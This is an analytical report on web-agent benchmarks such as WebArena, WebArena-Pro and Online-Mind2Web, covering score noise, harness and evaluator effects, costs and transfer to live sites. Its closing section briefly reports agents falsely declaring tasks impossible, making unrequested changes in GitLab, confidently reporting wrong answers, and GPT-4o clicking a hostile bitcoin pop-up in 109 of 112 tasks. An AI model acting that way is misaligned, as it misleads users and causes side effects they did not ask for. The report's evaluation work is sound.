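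If the chance of success on a task is p, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by p × (1 − p). Averaged over all tasks, this quantity is 71.7% − 68.0% = 3.7%. Two runs disagree on a task with probability 2 × p × (1 − p), so they should disagree on about 7.4% of tasks, or 60 of the 812. The standard deviation of the score from one run to the next is then

√(0.037 / 812) = 0.007

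or 0.7 percentage points. Two single runs of this agent would normally differ by less than two points. On 165 tasks, the same amount of randomness would allow a difference of about four points, which is more than WebAgent-R1's lead over WebRL. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's earlier system card lead to almost the same estimate (65.3% with one attempt and 69.5% with two).

Small models may be less consistent than Claude, and the calculation doesn't account for changes one task makes that affect the next. RL agents also vary because training the same model twice can produce different agents. Repeated test runs of one trained model don't measure this variation.

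### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a researcher can compare them better with a paired test than by their total scores. The test uses only the tasks that one agent completes and the other fails, because the rest don't help to distinguish the agents.

The Guide Text test by Gan and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 worked with and without a description of the route through the site, provides an example. These are the human-corrected results for the 165 tasks with a budget of 25 steps:

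| | Success with the guide | Failure with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the guide | 43 | 14 |
| Failure without the guide | 20 | 88 |

With the guide, 20 tasks went from failure to success and 14 went from success to failure, a net gain of six tasks, or 3.6 points. If the guide made no difference, each of these 34 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time (p = .392). With 34 changed tasks, the split would have to reach 24 to 10, a net gain of 8.5 points, for p to fall below .05.

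Pairing still makes the estimate more precise. An unpaired calculation from the two totals gives a 95% interval of −7 to +14 points for the guide's effect, while the paired interval is −3 to +11.

With a budget of 15 steps, eight tasks changed from failure to success and five changed the other way. Gan and colleagues report p = .549 for this comparison, but an exact test gives .581. Their value is correct for a split of seven to four, which they report for the 143 tasks that had a guide, so they probably copied that result into the row for all tasks. The difference is not statistically significant with either value.

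The other 22 tasks had no guide, so GPT-5.5 should have performed about equally well on them in both settings. Yet two of them (9%) changed outcome, one from failure to success and the other from success to failure. That is close to the 7.4% estimated for two identical runs of Claude Opus 4.6. In the 15-step test, 13 of all 165 outcomes changed (7.9%). So the guide may have had very little effect in that test, although GPT-5.5 could be more or less consistent than Claude.

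The differences between sites are too small to show a pattern. At 25 steps, the net gain of six tasks consists of gains of four in the CMS, two on the forum, and one each on GitLab and in the shop, minus a loss of two on the map. One or two different outcomes could reverse the result on most of these sites.

Most papers publish only totals, which rules out a full paired test, but totals still show the strongest result such a test could give. WebAgent-R1 completed four more tasks than WebRL. The evidence in its favour would be strongest if it had completed every task WebRL did plus four others, and even then a paired test would give p = .125. The actual evidence must be weaker, because WebRL completed more forum tasks, including at least one that WebAgent-R1 did not complete. These results therefore can't establish that WebAgent-R1 is better.

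### Baselines from different sources

A larger sample doesn't correct for differences in the conditions the agents worked under. For each baseline, Wei and colleagues used the higher of their own result and a published one, which prevents a poor reproduction from making the baseline look weak. This rule also raises baseline scores slightly, because the higher of two noisy measurements tends to be too high. That works against WebAgent-R1, so it doesn't explain the agent's lead.

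The rule mixes two sets of measurements in one table. WebRL's map score is 36.7%, which fits 11 successes out of 30 but no whole number of successes out of 26. WebAgent-R1's map score is 23.1%, which fits 6 out of 26 but no whole number out of 30. The scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and the older RL methods belong to the same set as WebRL's, and those for the reasoning models belong to the same set as WebAgent-R1's.

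The overall scores in both groups are consistent with 165 tasks. One likely explanation is that four tasks use the map together with another site, and only one group of researchers counted them as map tasks. The overall scores could still be comparable, but the map scores aren't. The table also combines runs by different teams, which may have used different versions of the prompt, the websites and the models, and those differences could affect the overall scores.

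Comparisons between papers can produce stranger results. In the harness of Wei and colleagues, o3 scored 39.4%, while the much newer GPT-5.5 scored at most 30.9% in the audit before human review. The unpaired interval for this difference is about −2 to +19 points, so luck alone could almost explain it. If the gap is real, the harness is the likely cause.

#### One model with four interfaces

*Web$hell* tests the harness directly. It gives GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, four different ways to read and operate web pages, while keeping the WebArena-Verified tasks, the 50-turn limit and the high reasoning effort the same.

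| Interface | What the agent works with | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch-then-Explore | Cleaned page text in files, plus basic browser actions | 26.4% |
| CLI-Anything Browser | Shell commands applied to the accessibility tree | 57.5% |
| Hybrid | Clean text, the accessibility tree and searchable files | 57.8% |
| Web$hell | Labelled page contents linked to the actions available for them | 67.9% |

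Scores differ by up to 41.5 points with the same model. Fetch-then-Explore is a weak competitor because its designers built it to search for information, and cleaned text often leaves out buttons and input fields. Among the three interfaces that show page controls, the best still leads by ten points. With 789 tasks, luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

In one example, the agent had to find an old article in a news archive. The hybrid interface showed the site's search form as an unlabeled text box and button, and the agent kept clicking "load more" until it ran out of turns. Web$hell kept the label with the form, so the agent searched for the article and found it. Web$hell also reports what changed on the page after each action.

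On the paper's two sets of navigation tasks, agents with Web$hell averaged 15.0 turns, compared with 24.1 for the hybrid, and cost slightly less per task ($0.022 compared with $0.024), so the extra success didn't require more computing. The researchers designed Web$hell and presumably knew how to use it best, so another team might find a smaller lead. Even so, a ten-point gain from the interface is larger than most gains that papers attribute to a planner or critic.

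### WebArena-Pro: coding agents and single-prompt agents

*WebArena-Pro*, from November 2026, uses a new set of sites to test the effect of a harness. Its 300 tasks use 20 self-hosted applications for work such as email, accounting, project notes, design and travel booking. Ninety-six tasks require more than one application, and 79 depend on audio or video. The benchmark avoids two of WebArena's problems by giving each task its own template and resetting the application before every task.

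People wrote a short list of criteria for each task. Where possible, programs check the state of the application, the visited addresses and the answer. A language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, judges the criteria that the programs can't settle. A task counts as a success only if the agent meets every criterion. In a test on 300 trajectories, the judge matched human labels on 89.5% of individual criteria.

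The single-prompt agents are versions of BrowserGym's GenericAgent. The others run in coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. These programs can operate the same browser and can also run shell commands, read and write local files, and start subagents for parts of a task. They are hard to classify as single-prompt or multi-prompt because one model may do all the work in a continuing conversation or delegate some of it to subagents.

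All agents had a limit of 50 browser steps and used high reasoning effort. The table shows the main results.

| Harness | Model | All tasks | One application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 32.8% | 9.4% |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with direct audio and video | 30.3% | 35.8% | 18.8% |
| GenericAgent | Gemma 4 31B | 30.3% | 38.2% | 13.5% |
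| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 52.9% | 37.5% |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 59.8% | 46.9% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model in both types of harness. In GenericAgent, it completed 30.3% of the tasks when it could process audio and video directly, and 29.3% when it had only transcripts and still frames. In OpenCode, where it also had only transcripts and frames, it completed 48.0%. The fairest comparison is between the two scores without direct audio and video. They differ by 18.7 points, or 56 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 26 points.

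On tasks without audio or video, Gemini still scored only 26.2% in the direct-audio version of GenericAgent, compared with 47.5% in OpenCode, so the gap doesn't come mainly from audio and video. The step limit may have mattered more. Across eight versions of GenericAgent, 52% of the failed runs reached the limit, compared with 14.5% for the coding agents. For example, Gemini in GenericAgent had to summarise a support ticket on a new page in a notes application, but it spent all 50 actions in the ticket system and never opened the notes application.

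This shows that changing the harness can help a great deal, but not which part of the harness was responsible. OpenCode changed the tools, how the agent requested page contents and how it managed its work, all at once. Gemini ran 1,126 shell commands in OpenCode over the 300 tasks, whereas GPT 6.1 Sol ran only 6 in Codex and scored higher. Shell access therefore can't be necessary for a good result, although Gemini may have benefited from it.

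The choice of tasks could also favour one type of harness. Before release, the researchers ran each candidate task with a language-model agent and discarded the tasks it solved on its first attempt. If that agent resembled GenericAgent, the remaining tasks would be unusually hard for GenericAgent.

The model also affects the score, as Kimi 3.1 Pro scored 12.7 points higher than Gemini when both ran in OpenCode. The tie between Codex and Claude Code is harder to interpret because they differ in both model and harness, and a model may work better in a harness from its own developer. With 300 tasks, neither Codex nor Claude Code is clearly better than Kimi in OpenCode.

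#### What the runs cost

A more successful agent wasn't always more expensive. These are the recorded charges for all 300 tasks, including retries but not the cost of hosting the applications. The last column is each total divided by the number of completed tasks.

| Agent | Total cost | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent with Claude Opus 4.7 | about $800 | $10.50 |
| OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | $689 | $4.13 |
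| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | $386 | $2.06 |
| OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro | $340 | $1.87 |
| Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol | $166 | $0.89 |

The agent with the simplest harness was the most expensive. Its model, which is older than Opus 5.5, may be part of the reason. Costs also depend on each provider's prices and on how much repeated text it can reuse from earlier calls at a discount.

The researchers caution that performance differences "cannot generally be attributed to model capability or harness design alone". They add that a shared limit of 50 steps doesn't give agents equal computing resources, since the agents differ in how many tokens they use, how often they look at the page and which tools they have. They recommend controlled comparisons and repeated runs. Their own comparison between OpenCode and GenericAgent with Gemini comes closest to being controlled, but it still compares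 two whole packages.

### The current ranking on WebArena

Steel.dev publicly ranks 52 systems on the original WebArena, with notes on their models and sources that it last checked in October 2026. WebTactix, a multi-prompt agent that uses the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2, is first with 74.3%. It uses one prompt to turn the request into a list of requirements, others to explore several possible actions in parallel browser tabs, and another to compare the resulting pages and choose a branch.

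The project's page, *WebTactix*, reports that the agent completed 594 tasks and failed 205, and that the remaining 13 had no valid result in the logs. The 74.3% score leaves out those 13 tasks (594/799). Counting them as failures lowers it to 73.2% (594/812). WebTactix would still be first, but its lead over OpAgent would shrink from 2.7 points to 1.6, which chance could easily explain. Eight of the 13 are GitLab tasks, so the GitLab score would drop more, from 68.6% to 65.6%.

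The next table adds Anthropic's own results to entries from the ranking. It describes each system because the labels for the four kinds of agent overlap.

| System | Success rate | Model and type of agent |
|---|---|---|
| WebTactix | 73.2% of all tasks | DeepSeek V3.2, multi-prompt search |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | Gemini 3 Pro and a trained visual model, multi-prompt |
| ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2% | GPT-5, multi-prompt with site-specific tips |
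| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.0% | One model with general prompts |
| Claude Code with GBOX | 68.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a visual model, site-specific prompts |
| DeepSky Agent | 66.9% | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.3% | One model with general prompts |
| Narada | 64.2% | Not disclosed |
| IBM CUGA | 61.7% | Multi-prompt, exact model not disclosed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.9% | One model, no external tools |
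| OpenAI Computer-Using Agent | 58.1% | GPT-4o vision with reasoning trained by RL |
| Gemma 3 12B from *Thinking vs. Doing* | 26.1% | Small model trained by RL on web tasks |

Some agents are better documented than others. WebTactix has a breakdown by site, and OpAgent and ColorBrowserAgent have papers that explain their methods. Steel.dev found no public source for DeepSky apart from an earlier community list, so nobody outside the company can tell what kind of agent earned the score. Narada's result comes from the company's blog, which doesn't name the exact models.

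Multi-prompt agents hold the first three places, but the ranking doesn't establish that the additional prompts are the reason. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 through its computer-use interface with screenshots, page structure and general instructions. OpAgent used a different model and also had site-specific advice. Its lead over Claude is 3.6 points, with an unpaired interval of about −1 to +8. ColorBrowserAgent gained 7.2 points from its tips on WebArena-Lite. If the tips added as much on the full benchmark, it would score about 64% without them, which is below Claude's score with general instructions.

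The evaluators also differ. Anthropic used the official ones but replaced GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge for flexible text answers and rewrote the judge's prompt. A Claude judge may be more accurate than GPT-4, or it may favour answers from another Claude model. Measuring how much the change affected the 68.0% score would require scoring the same trajectories with both versions of the judge.

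Two entries based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 come closer to a matched pair. The model scored 58.5% in Anthropic's tests, where it ran alone with general prompts, and 68.0% inside Claude Code with GBOX, an added system for finding things on the screen. The 9.5-point gain is too large to be luck, but it combines the effects of a coding agent, a second model, site-specific prompts and possibly a different judge. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 68.0%, with the changed judge but none of the other additions. A better model can therefore replace a good deal of work on the harness, at least on these sites.

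The ranking is even less useful for judging RL. Gemma 3 12B is far smaller than the leading models, and the published scores for WebRL and WebAgent-R1 are only for WebArena-Lite. The developers of the large models also use RL, so comparing "RL agents" with the rest would partly be comparing small academic models with large commercial ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026) reports 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2 on WebArena-Verified, with both models using page structure and screenshots. These scores don't belong in the table above because WebArena-Verified is a version of the benchmark with different task wordings and evaluators. The 1.9-point improvement is also smaller than the five-point margin of error for an unpaired difference on 812 tasks.

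The table includes none of the newest models. OpenAI has since released GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5, and WebArena-Pro tested both. A system may rank near the top of WebArena because its developers submitted a result and the developers of stronger systems did not.

### How to design a fair test

A fair test would change only the feature in question and keep the model, tasks, site knowledge and evaluator the same. Each kind of agent needs its own comparison:

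| Question | Agents to compare |
|---|---|
| Do additional prompts help? | One prompt, several prompts, and one prompt repeated with voting until it has used as many tokens |
| Does reasoning help? | One model in one harness at low, medium and high reasoning effort |
| Does RL on web tasks help? | One model after behaviour cloning and after RL, plus the cloned model with written tips about the same sites |

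Every agent in a comparison should have an equal chance to perform well. If researchers spend weeks tuning the prompts of a new multi-prompt agent, they should also tune the single-prompt agent. They can tune on half of the templates and keep the other half for the final test. They should also measure success at several levels of spending, because agents limited to the same number of steps can differ greatly in tokens and cost.

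WebArena-Verified is the best available option for scoring because its evaluators don't use a language model. The harness should reset the sites before each task, as WebArena-Pro does. Researchers also need to decide in advance how to handle crashed runs. Repeating them for every agent or counting them all as failures would be fair, but removing only one agent's crashed tasks would not.

To help judge how many runs are enough, the table shows how large a true difference between two agents must be for a paired test to detect it about 80% of the time. It assumes that the agents disagree on 20% of tasks, about as often as GPT-5.5 did with and without the guide at 25 steps, and that each agent is as consistent as Claude Opus 4.6. It ignores the correlation within templates, and including it would make all the numbers larger.

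| Tasks | Runs per agent | Standard error of the difference | Difference the test can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 1 | 3.5 points | about 10 points |
| 165 | 5 | 2.9 points | about 8 points |
| 812 | 1 | 1.6 points | about 4.4 points |
| 812 | 5 | 1.3 points | about 3.6 points |

WebArena-Lite is too small to detect a gain of three to six points, even with five runs. Repeating the runs reduces random variation within each task, but not the uncertainty that comes from having so few tasks. The full benchmark is large enough to detect most gains in that range.

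For the analysis, researchers should average each agent's results over its runs and subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on every task. They should then average these differences within each template. With K templates and a difference D for each, the estimated effect is the mean of D, with a standard error of

SD(D) / √K

This calculation keeps the pairing, accounts for repeated runs and doesn't treat tasks from the same template as independent. Publishing the results for every task and run would let others check them or combine them with new experiments.

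Such a test need not be expensive for prompted agents. Running two agents five times each on 812 tasks takes 8,120 attempts. *Web$hell* reports a cost of $0.022 to $0.044 per task for GPT-5.6 Luna on navigation tasks. At that rate, the model calls would cost roughly $180 to $360. A leading model would cost more, and servers and researchers' time would add to the total.

RL needs a larger budget because the training has to be repeated as well as the testing. If researchers train one agent and test it five times, they learn how well that agent performs, but not whether the training method reliably produces a good one. They would learn more about the method by training several agents separately and testing each once than by testing the best one many times.

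## What does a WebArena score say about other websites and tasks?

A WebArena score is a fair guide to how an agent handles short tasks on similar software, but it is much less reliable for longer tasks, unreliable connections and unfamiliar websites. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 42.8% to at most 6.8% when researchers gave it more tedious tasks on the same sites. Another agent succeeded on 70% fewer tasks when researchers simulated network errors. Too few agents have comparable scores on WebArena and on live websites to show how well WebArena scores predict live performance.

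### What fixed sites leave out

Every WebArena run uses the same copy of the shop, with the same menus, products and prices, whereas real sites change. Mind2Web is an older collection of tasks that people wrote for real websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 of these tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference route.

Real sites also have a wider range of page elements. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists elaborate date pickers, range selectors, endless scrolling, pop-up banners and content embedded from other sites as rare or missing in simulated environments.

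The agent starts each task logged in, so it never sees a login page or has to enter a security code. The sites have no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that many real sites use to block automated visitors. Mistakes have no real consequences, because an order in the test shop charges nobody and a reset removes it.

Tests on live websites avoid some of these difficulties too. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection. *FocusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents that operate graphical interfaces, excludes tasks that fail an accessibility check from the success rate. An agent can therefore score well on live sites even if bot checks would often stop it in normal use.

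### What fixed sites make possible

In return, researchers can start each run from the same state and check the end state. Akkil and colleagues show how hard both are on live sites. They audited WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, many of which had already passed. Another task is to find locksmiths that are "open now", so the right answer depends on the hour and the time zone. ESPN's front page can show different sports depending on the visitor's country.

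OpenAI's web agent Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks after they were rewritten and the rules were fixed, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on the original version. Because the tasks changed too, the whole gap isn't necessarily an error in OpenAI's figure. Operator's success rate also ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com, so even a reliable average over 15 sites is a poor prediction for any one of them.

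### Longer tasks on the same sites

*WebChoreArena* keeps WebArena's sites but has more tedious tasks. Its 532 tasks use the shop, the CMS, GitLab and the forum. One task is to add up the comments on the top 40 forum posts, and another is to find pricing rules on one page and apply them to an order on a different page. The researchers kept the self-hosted sites because nobody could maintain reference answers for such tasks on a live shop, where products and reviews change constantly.

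They tested five models in both AgentOccam and the BrowserGym agent.

| Model | AgentOccam | BrowserGym agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 48.3% |

GPT-4o had completed 42.8% of WebArena's tasks in preliminary tests, so familiarity with the software was not enough to do well on the new tasks. Part of the drop is by design, since the annotators tried early task ideas on a Claude-based agent and used its weaknesses to refine them.

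Two agents with similar WebArena scores can differ a great deal on harder tasks. The newer models scored about the same on WebArena, but in the BrowserGym agent, GPT-5 completed twice as many WebChoreArena tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One likely reason for the similar WebArena scores is that faulty tasks hold down the scores of good agents. The researchers reviewed 229 tasks that three models had all failed and found mistakes in the task or its evaluation in about 134 of them, roughly a fifth of the 684 tasks they considered. They therefore estimate that scores under the original evaluators would stop rising at around 80%.

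Eight students attempted one task per template and succeeded 50.2% of the time. They failed mostly because they missed instructions or miscounted. With fewer than 120 attempts, the margin of error is about nine points, so we can't conclude that people are still better than GPT-5 at these tasks.

ColorBrowserAgent, which is given tips about the sites, scored 47.9%, apparently also with GPT-5. That is no better than the BrowserGym agent, which has no such tips but writes down what it needs to remember at every step. So ColorBrowserAgent ranked high on WebArena but did not lead on longer tasks.

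### The same tasks with a faulty connection

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, kept the tasks and sites the same but changed the connection. Their program sits between the browser and the website and alters some of the responses. To simulate a network error, it waits ten seconds and then returns an error page. To simulate a server error, it returns error code 500. A person would normally refresh the page and carry on.

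SteP ran with GPT-4o on 660 WebArena tasks, without the map and with a limit of 20 steps. In two of the conditions, it was also told to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Condition | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 12.6 |
| Network error | 3.7% | 3.2 |
| Network error, with the instruction | 7.1% | 6.4 |
| Server error | 5.3% | 3.0 |
| Server error, with the instruction | 9.0% | 7.8 |

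The number of steps helps explain the losses. After a network error, the agent tended to declare the task impossible and stop. This answer is correct for WebArena's few impossible tasks, so the agent may have achieved some of its roughly 24 remaining successes by giving up.

The instruction recovered about half of the lost successes. On WebVoyager, with a different agent, network errors reduced the success rate from 42.0% to 2.0%, and the instruction brought it back to 41.0%. On REAL, a set of tasks on copies of popular websites, the instruction didn't help with network errors.

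The experiment shows that agents with the same WebArena score could differ greatly in how they handle an ordinary error page, because WebArena rarely tests this. The results are not a good estimate of how much a current agent would lose, because GPT-4o is old and SteP started at only 12.4%, far below the score of about 33% it got with GPT-4 Turbo in earlier tests.

Agents can also learn to recover from such failures. In the 2026 version of *WAREX*, Qwen3-8B's recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms after the researchers trained it on recorded recoveries. This could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 45% to 85%.

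### Scores on live websites

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Each task starts on a particular site, and the agent isn't allowed to use Google. About three quarters of the tasks take a person ten steps or fewer. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third person settled disagreements.

In the original Online-Mind2Web tests, Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. Four other agents scored between 28% and 31%, although some agents had reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager. The difference was partly because WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened one result could solve 51% of a WebVoyager sample, but only 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample.

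Scores have risen quickly since then. Yutori, a company that makes its own web agent, keeps a set of rankings called *Computer-use leaderboards*. In August 2026, an agent called Hark ranked first, with human judges scoring it at 97.7%. Hark failed only about seven tasks, which is too few to separate the best agents.

The best WebArena score is about 74%. A higher score on real websites wouldn't show that they are easier, because human judges can accept any valid route and any clear answer, while WebArena's original evaluators reject some correct ones. Other tests on real sites are much harder. Steel.dev ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 first on ClawBench, a set of everyday online tasks, with a score of 33.3%.

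#### Who judged the run?

Online-Mind2Web also has an automatic judge, WebJudge, which lists a task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent met the requirements. With o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of the original attempts. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* ranking from April 2026 includes four agents with both human and automatic scores, all published by Yutori.

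| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Yutori Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Claude 4.0 scores above Claude 4.5 in human evaluation but well below it under WebJudge. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) finds that the measured gap between two agents also changed when a single judge applied two different success rules to the same saved runs.

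#### Do WebArena scores predict live scores?

The table shows four systems with published results on both benchmarks.

| System | WebArena | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| WebChallenger with GLM-4-32B | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (Operator) | 58.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% (WebArena-Verified) | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.0% | 65.8% or 90.5% |

Systems with higher WebArena scores also tend to do better on live sites, as one would expect if both scores partly reflect the strength of the model. But Claude Opus 4.6 has two very different live scores. The news site Le Fil IA, in *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), reports 65.8% with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. Steel.dev reports 90.5% for the same model in a harness called Agent Browser Protocol. Claude and GPT-5.4 are nearly tied on WebArena and its Verified version, but on live sites Claude is either level with GPT-5.4 or 27 points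 behind it, depending on which figure is used.

Online-Mind2Web changes the sites, the tasks and the judge, so comparing it with WebArena can't show which change caused a difference in scores. Nobody has published a cleaner test that gives the same agents matching tasks on WebArena's Magento shop and on several real shops, with people judging every run.

### Can an agent learn a site from its own failures?

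An agent that does badly on a new site might improve by reflecting on its mistakes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026). Their experiments on WebArena-Verified used ReasoningBank, a system in which the agent writes lessons after an attempt and retrieves relevant ones for later tasks, without changing the model's weights.

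The experiment worked as follows for each of eight models on each of four sites:

1. The researchers set aside about a quarter of the site's tasks as held-out tasks, which the agent never used for learning.
2. From the rest, they chose up to 30 tasks that the model had failed three times in a row.
3. The agent attempted these tasks in turn and wrote lessons only from its failures. It received no reference answers and no verdicts from the evaluator.
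4. After each new set of lessons, it tried the failed task once more.
5. At several points, the researchers tested it on the held-out tasks with its lessons fixed.

The agents repaired between 3.5% and 15.4% of their failures. Some of these repairs were probably luck. A model that completes a task one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, and may then complete it on the fifth attempt without having learned anything.

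Most of the 32 model-site combinations finished at or below their starting score on the held-out tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 47.8% in the CMS. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repaired 11.1% of its failures on the forum, but its held-out score there fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. Qwen3.5-4B had the largest reported drop, from 25.9% to 7.4% on the forum.

There were only 27 held-out forum tasks, so that drop is a change from seven successes to two, and a paired test would give p = .06 at best. The results are therefore weak evidence that the lessons did harm, but better evidence that they didn't help much, since few combinations improved.

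The researchers also read the lessons that agents had written in three other environments. Many were wrong or too broad. One agent turned the advice to go back before starting a new search into a rule to always go back from a results page. In four of five tests that used only correct lessons, the final held-out score was still no higher than with no lessons. The correct lessons were often too closely tied to the original task.

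In tests with Qwen3.5-27B, lessons from successful attempts gave the highest final held-out scores on all four WebArena-Verified sites. The lessons came from tasks the model could already complete reliably, so the two conditions differed in their tasks as well as their outcomes. The researchers also used the evaluator to select the successes, and someone would have to do that checking on a company's own site.

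### What each kind of agent can take to a new site

Hand-written guidance transfers to the fewest other websites and tasks. ColorBrowserAgent's tips also helped with WebChoreArena's tasks, but a tip about Magento's report menu is useless on a site that runs different software. It might help in another Magento shop, though nobody has tested that.

Exploring a site before the test is easier to repeat elsewhere, because a program can do it. WebChallenger's 51.0% on Online-Mind2Web suggests that its overall design works on live sites, but how much its saved site map contributes there is unknown, because the test that removed the map covered only WebArena-Lite. Clicking every link could also be risky on a real site if some of the links change an account.

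For RL, the range of training sites probably matters a lot. The agent in *WebGym* practised on many live websites and improved on unfamiliar ones. MolmoWeb 2, a family of open agents that the research institute Ai2 released in December 2026, also practised on live websites. Its largest model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 65.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 under the same judge, according to Le Fil IA. Ai2 still expects some users to train the model further, and in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (2026), Wiggers suggests that developers adapt the agents to the websites they care about.

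These results don't show that training on WebArena's few sites transfers to other websites. Testing WebRL and WebAgent-R1 on unfamiliar websites after behaviour cloning and again after RL would measure this, but nobody has published that comparison for either agent.

General reasoning models don't depend on training with WebArena's tasks, so they might transfer best. Kapoor and colleagues ran several models on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. The table combines their results with those from their current leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*.

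| Model | Kind | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| o3 | reasoning | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 42.3% | 32.0% |

The reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 in the SeeAct harness and worse in Browser-Use. Each score comes from one run, so the smaller gaps could be luck, but the reversal is hard to explain if reasoning helps equally in every harness. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from extended reasoning in either harness. These models are from 2025, and the leaderboard has stopped adding new ones. Nobody has published a test that runs current models in the same harness, at several levels of reasoning effort, on both WebArena and live sites.

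### What success rate leaves unmeasured

An agent can reach the right end state and still cause harm along the way. Suppose it has to add a colleague to a GitLab project, but adds the wrong person before adding the right one. If the evaluator checks only whether the colleague is a member, the run scores 1 even though the wrong person also has access to the code.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) measures this kind of problem on two of WebArena's sites, GitLab and the CMS, and on SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer relations. Its 375 tasks have 3,057 policies, about eight per task. A policy might require the agent to ask the user before it deletes anything. Separate evaluators check whether the agent followed the policies.

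Even a low rate of violations can matter when there are this many rules. If an agent had a 5% chance of breaking each of eight policies, and the violations were independent, it would follow all of them in 66% of its runs. If violations were also equally common in successes and failures, such an agent with a 60% success rate would complete about 40% of its tasks without a violation.

WebArena also doesn't test how agents respond to hostile content. Kara and colleagues added a free-bitcoin pop-up to the 112 tasks in REAL, and GPT-4o clicked its button in 109 of them. Newer models may be more careful, but a normal WebArena score can't show whether they are.

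Success rate also doesn't measure how long the user has to wait. On Online-Mind2Web, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and some difficult tasks took it up to 44 minutes. Success rate also doesn't distinguish between an agent that admits it has failed and one that confidently reports a wrong answer. Both score 0, but the second can do the user much more harm.

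Researchers could measure some of this without running new agents. WebArena-Verified already saves the browser's requests to each site, so they could go through the successful runs and count the changes that the task didn't call for.
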